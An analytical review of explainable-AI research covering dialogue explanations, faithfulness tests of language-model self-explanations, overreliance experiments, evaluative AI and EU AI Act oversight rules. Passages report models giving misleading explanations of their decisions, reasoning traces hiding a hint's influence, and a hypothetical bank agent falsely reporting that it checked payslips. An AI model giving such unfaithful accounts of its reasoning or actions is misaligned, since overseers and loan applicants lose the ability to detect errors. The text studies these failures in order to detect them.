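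The experiment provides little evidence on whether dialogue is better than a fixed text, because both groups had a dialogue. The dialogues were also text-only, so the model had no access to nods or puzzled looks. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far behind the models of late 2026. The topics were ordinary facts, whereas XAI is supposed to explain an AI system's own decisions.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model, so it is unclear whether current models have the same weakness. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It reports that users contribute more of their own thinking when the model gives scaffolded support, but this is an association, and it concerns participation rather than understanding. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) questions whether these exchanges are conversations at all,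 because the interface fixes who speaks when and users often just reword a request until they get the output they want.

### When a fluent explanation is wrong about the model

A language model's explanation of its own decision is much harder to check than an explanation of Quarto, which anyone can compare with the rules. Adaptation may make this worse, because a system that learns which explanations satisfy a listener can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

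Xuan's chatbot avoids part of the problem by using a language model only to interpret the question and phrase the reply. Ordinary software runs SHAP or another method on the credit model and supplies the numbers. When a language model made the decision, the explanation has often come only from that same model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such self-explanations on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a decision, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other language models then predicted what it would decide in a similar case, with and without the explanation. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

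$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If predictors go from 70 to 80 percent correct, for instance, the score is 33 percent.

Scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations carried some information about its behaviour. They also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, gave for the same decisions. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that an outside observer lacks. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes,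 the model chose to swerve into the men.

I think these results justify using self-explanations as evidence but not relying on them alone. The test measures prediction, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. A stated reason could help people predict a model's behaviour well without describing how the model computed its answer.

The predictors in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. They also predicted more accurately when given its explanations. So the benefit isn't limited to language models, though GPT-4 is an old model and the questions were about general knowledge.

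When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning text and the answer shown to the user can differ in faithfulness. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this in 12 open-weight models that received multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. The two differed in 55.4 percent of the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, with rates for individual models between 19.6 and 94.7 percent. Some models might have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint, so the hint did not necessarily influence every case. Still, the rates vary so much that we can learn little about one model from another's result.

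Someone who sees only what such a model shows could have a long, well-adapted conversation about its reasons without learning that something important was left out. Rerunning the model on a changed case can reveal the omission, as it did with the traffic dilemma, but asking more questions may not.

### Agentic interpretability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have proposed something very similar to co-construction for language models. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, they argue that a model should help people understand it over several turns of conversation. It should take the initiative and learn what the user knows, so that the user can understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals.

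The picture of the user serves the same purpose as $M_t$ in the centre's framework, and both groups draw on research into how teachers adjust to learners. But the June 2025 version cites neither the centre's founding paper nor Miller's survey. Kim's group seems to have reached the idea independently, which counts in the idea's favour but also means that its proposal doesn't build on the centre's earlier work.

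The purposes differ too. Kim and colleagues hope that people will learn from AI concepts that no human yet has, such as new ideas in chess. They treat the AI as a teacher, and success depends on how much the person learns. The centre gives the explainee more say over what is explained. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know about one decision and has little interest in the model's most original concepts.

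The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive one could mislead the user, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two by having researchers question a model while altering its internal workings, so that a false account would have to fit the visible effects of those changes. That would address the faithfulness problem more directly than conversation alone, but they haven't tested it.

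*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the resulting interpretation depends on the path of each conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and propose that the model write a summary at the end for others to check. A summary preserves what the model said so that people can dispute it, but it doesn't make the account more faithful.

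### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Kim and colleagues propose judging success partly by whether people can predict how a model will behave on new examples, much as Mindlin's group did. The same test could settle the dispute over dialogue if it compared four groups that all learned about real decisions by the same AI system.

| Group | What participants receive |
|---|---|
| Fixed | A carefully written explanation |
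| Questions | Answers to anything they ask, with no checks on their understanding |
| Adaptive | The same, plus monitoring and scaffolding |
| Replay | A recording of an adaptive conversation with somebody else |

All four groups would need equal time, and every answer would have to come from the same tools. If the questions group did better than the fixed group, that would support interaction in general. To support the centre's stronger claim, the adaptive group would have to do better than both the questions group, whose members are just as active, and the replay group, who see the same material without having it fitted to them. If the adaptive group only matched the questions group, Sokol and Flach's simpler approach would be the better choice.

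The experiment would have to be large, because the difference between two good forms of dialogue is probably small. In Fichtel's study, the gap in enabledness was 2.5 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of that size with the usual 80 percent probability would take about 1,300 people per group.

The test should also include decisions for which the obvious reason is wrong. For example, a high earner might be approved but would lose that approval by paying off a loan. Users of a system whose explanations only sound plausible would then make wrong predictions.

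## Does explanation help people oversee AI?

Someone could learn to predict every decision a credit model makes and still not know which of those decisions are wrong. To oversee an AI, people must be able to notice a wrong output, contest it and, if they have the authority, override it. The centre's second phase links explanation to people's right to contest an AI's output. This assumes that people who understand an output are better able to see what is wrong with it.

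The husky experiment supports that assumption, because anyone can tell that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. A loan officer reviewing a single application has a harder job, because a high income looks like a sensible reason to approve a loan even when the applicant is about to default. Explanations can expose bad reasons, but they may not help people catch the many wrong outputs that have sensible reasons behind them.

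### Conversation and overreliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right 70 percent of the time.

One group saw only the advice. Another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. The other three groups got the same explanations through a chat. The first chat offered preset questions, and the second also steered people towards the features behind their own first decision. The third used GPT-4, so people could type freely.

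The most useful results come from cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. There were only two possible answers, so either the person or the AI had to be right.

| Help | Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chat with preset questions | 23% | 60% | 67% |
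| Chat about the user's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Chat run by GPT-4 | 11% | 48% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which is called overreliance. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group, but He and colleagues report no significant difference between GPT-4 and the simpler chats. They added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. The AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applications, so each person's score in the first column depends on very few cases, but the fall from 57 to 11 percent is still large.

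Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. All of them scored below the 70 percent they would have achieved by accepting every AI recommendation, so human review lowered accuracy.

Conversation did not significantly improve people's understanding or trust compared with the dashboard, although the paper's abstract says it improved both. On the one objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than everyone else who had explanations. That measure compared the features people said they had used with the features that most influenced the model. This test is questionable because someone who spots an error has good reason to use different features from the model.

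He and colleagues suggest that people overrelied on the system because of an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the feeling of understanding something in more detail than one really does. People who felt they understood the system better also tended to overrely on it more. However, people who were generally inclined to trust automation also reported more understanding, so that inclination may explain part of the link. The experiment also didn't use the usual test for the illusion, which is to ask people for a step-by-step explanation and then have them rate their understanding again. Fatigue is another possible cause, since the GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for those who saw only the advice.

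Dialogue does not have to create this illusion. In Mindlin's experiment, the chat group predicted the model better without feeling more confident. The chats in He's study also included no checks of what people had understood, so they didn't test co-construction. The result is still a problem for the centre, because checking that an officer understands an explanation does not show when the output is wrong. Monitoring would have to include asking when the advice might fail.

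A field experiment found similar deference among people judging real proposals. According to Harvard Business School, 72 experts and 156 non-experts screened 48 entries to a health equity competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendations to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its written reasons. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the reasons made people follow the AI more without improving their decisions. They were especially likely to follow it when it recommended rejection, so they turned down more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers conclude that people accepted persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. In an earlier version of the results, both AI groups outperformed people who worked alone, so the evidence that reasons increased deference is stronger than the evidence that they made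 decisions worse.

### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, had already argued from earlier failures of this kind that an AI should stop giving recommendations for some decisions. Miller imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, who tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence instead asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it.

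Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. A doctor using such a system would propose a diagnosis, look at the evidence for and against it, and then do the same for other diagnoses. The system might narrow down the options, but the doctor would choose which ones to examine. Miller expects this to lead to better decisions because a recommendation tends to fix people's attention on one option, and because experts already work by forming a few hypotheses and looking for evidence about each. Miller intends the approach for fairly high-stakes decisions that arise rarely enough to leave time for it, and for which a person is accountable.

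This changes the emphasis of Miller's earlier work, which treated contrastive explanation as the model to follow. Explaining why the AI chose A instead of B leaves out the evidence for B, which someone needs if B is correct.

Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea in 2024 on house prices. Their system calculated how strongly each feature *x* of a house supported a hypothesis *h*, such as "the price is low":

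$$\text{weight of evidence}=\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \text{not }h)}$$

If 60 percent of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20 percent of the rest, being old has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a low price. A negative weight counts against a low price.

The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, so they had to work out which price it referred to. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model got half of them wrong.

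| Measure | Prediction and evidence | Evidence with prediction hidden | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between how likely people thought an answer was and whether it was correct (1 or 0), so lower is better. The evaluative group's score was significantly better than the other two groups' scores, but the improvement was small. Someone who gave their chosen price a likelihood of 50 percent every time would score 0.25, better than any of the groups did. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the evidence was better than no help.

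Whether hiding recommendations helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with people who saw the prediction, the evaluative group rejected about 20.6 percentage points more of the wrong predictions and 6.6 points more of the right ones. If those rates held for other models and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then found the right price, hiding the predictions would reduce the number of correct answers whenever the model was wrong less than about 24 percent of the time. Many systems in use are probably wrong less often than that. A bank might still hide predictions if one missed error cost it more than several needless objections.

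In a smaller experiment, 95 people explained their choices. The model's evidence pointed clearly to a medium price for one expensive house, and every participant who used the evaluative system wrongly chose medium. Hiding a recommendation doesn't help much when the evidence comes from the same mistaken model.

### A test with no improvement

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable test from Paderborn University. The 375 participants each saw 20 characteristics of four people and estimated the probability that each person's income was above the median. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evidence was SHAP values from a simple model, shown as bar charts and text. People in the evaluative group had to click to see the evidence for or against a high income.

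| Help | Participants | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 |
| Evidence | 64 | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 |

The model alone scored 0.178. The differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154), so the evaluative group's poor score may be due to chance. Kornowicz planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, and scores based on four estimates per person are noisy, so a small benefit could easily have gone undetected.

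About 63 percent of the evaluative group opened both sets of evidence for all four people, usually opening the second within a few seconds of the first. When the group later described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left some of their thinking to the AI, which is the opposite of what Miller intended.

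The designs differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. Le's comparison groups all had some form of AI help, while Kornowicz also included people who worked alone. Kornowicz's participants had to ask for evidence, whereas Le's system showed some by default. The income model was wrong about 5 of the 20 sampled people, which is close to the error rate at which hiding predictions stops helping in Le's data.

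The number of options may matter most. If an income can only be above or below the median, evidence for one answer is evidence against the other. Users have no third hypothesis to consider, which removes much of the reason for evaluative AI. Kornowicz also didn't report how often people followed the model when it was wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about overreliance.

Miller's proposal inspired the chat about the user's own reasons in He's study, which makes that chat a later test of evaluative AI. It performed no better than the chat with preset questions, but it still showed people the AI's recommendation, so it tested only part of the idea. Evaluative AI has one favourable result, from a team that included its inventor, and its value for difficult decisions by experts remains unknown.

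### Distrust as a goal

He and colleagues had expected a good interface to increase trust. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), four researchers from Bielefeld and Paderborn, question whether increasing trust should be the goal. They argue that distrust is healthy when relying on a system conflicts with someone's autonomy or legitimate interests. An accurate explanation may then be useful because it gives people grounds for distrust.

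Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a person's risk of illness. If an insurer uses it to set premiums, customers have reason to be suspicious even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer gains by overestimating the risk. Improving the model would not remove that incentive. They also borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a *risk*, which people take when they make a decision themselves, and a *danger*, which they face when someone else makes it. A bank that adopts a credit model takes a risk, but the applicant had no say and faces a danger, so on this view it makes little sense to ask the applicant to trust the model.

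This is a good reply to anyone who judges explanations by how much trust they create. It is less helpful to a designer, because the paper contains no experiment and no method for producing distrust in the right cases. Le's results show how difficult it is to produce healthy distrust rather than general suspicion. Compared with people who saw the model's prediction, people who saw only the evidence followed the model's errors less often but rejected its correct predictions more than twice as often.

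Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that psychological research has found a similar problem. Distrust helps people in unusual situations, but it also makes them disbelieve correct information. Pausing to consider whether something is accurate helps mainly those who already know the subject, so a loan officer may benefit more than an applicant.

The applicant may instead object to the bank's incentives, or to automated lending altogether, which doesn't require finding an error in the score. Experiments that count correct answers don't measure whether explanations help people raise such objections.

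### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act deals separately with the people who supervise a system and those affected by it. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. Human overseers must be able to understand such a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Results from He suggest that explanations meant to aid understanding could make that bias worse.

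According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can obtain clear and meaningful explanations from the organisation using a high-risk system when its decision significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A loan applicant could therefore learn why the bank refused the loan, but not whether the model was right.

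The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements in Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in one of the postponed sections, so its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear.

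### When the AI explains its own actions

In the experiments above, the AI gave advice and a person made the decision. An autonomous agent carries out many steps itself, and its supervisor may see only the agent's report of what it did. Suppose a bank's agent collects an applicant's documents, checks their income and sends an approval. The loan officer asks whether it compared the stated income with the payslips, and the agent says it did. If that is false, more questions may not reveal it, because the same agent answers them.

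Rerunning the agent on a similar application could show how it tends to behave, but not what it did the first time. To find that out, the officer needs evidence that the agent didn't produce and can't edit, such as the document system's record of which files the agent opened. If the agent never opened the payslips, its account is wrong.

Miller's approach suits this situation if the officer treats the agent's report as a hypothesis and looks elsewhere for evidence that supports or contradicts it. The explanation is still useful because the officer can use it to decide which records to check, and it may include the reason for a step, which a log doesn't record. The Amsterdam chatbot's provenance records could be used for the same kind of checking, provided that the model answering the questions doesn't also write them.

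A long task can produce far more records than anyone will read. The bank could use another AI to summarise them, but it would need to check that summary too. It could at least estimate how often the agent's claims are false by checking a random sample of them against the original logs.
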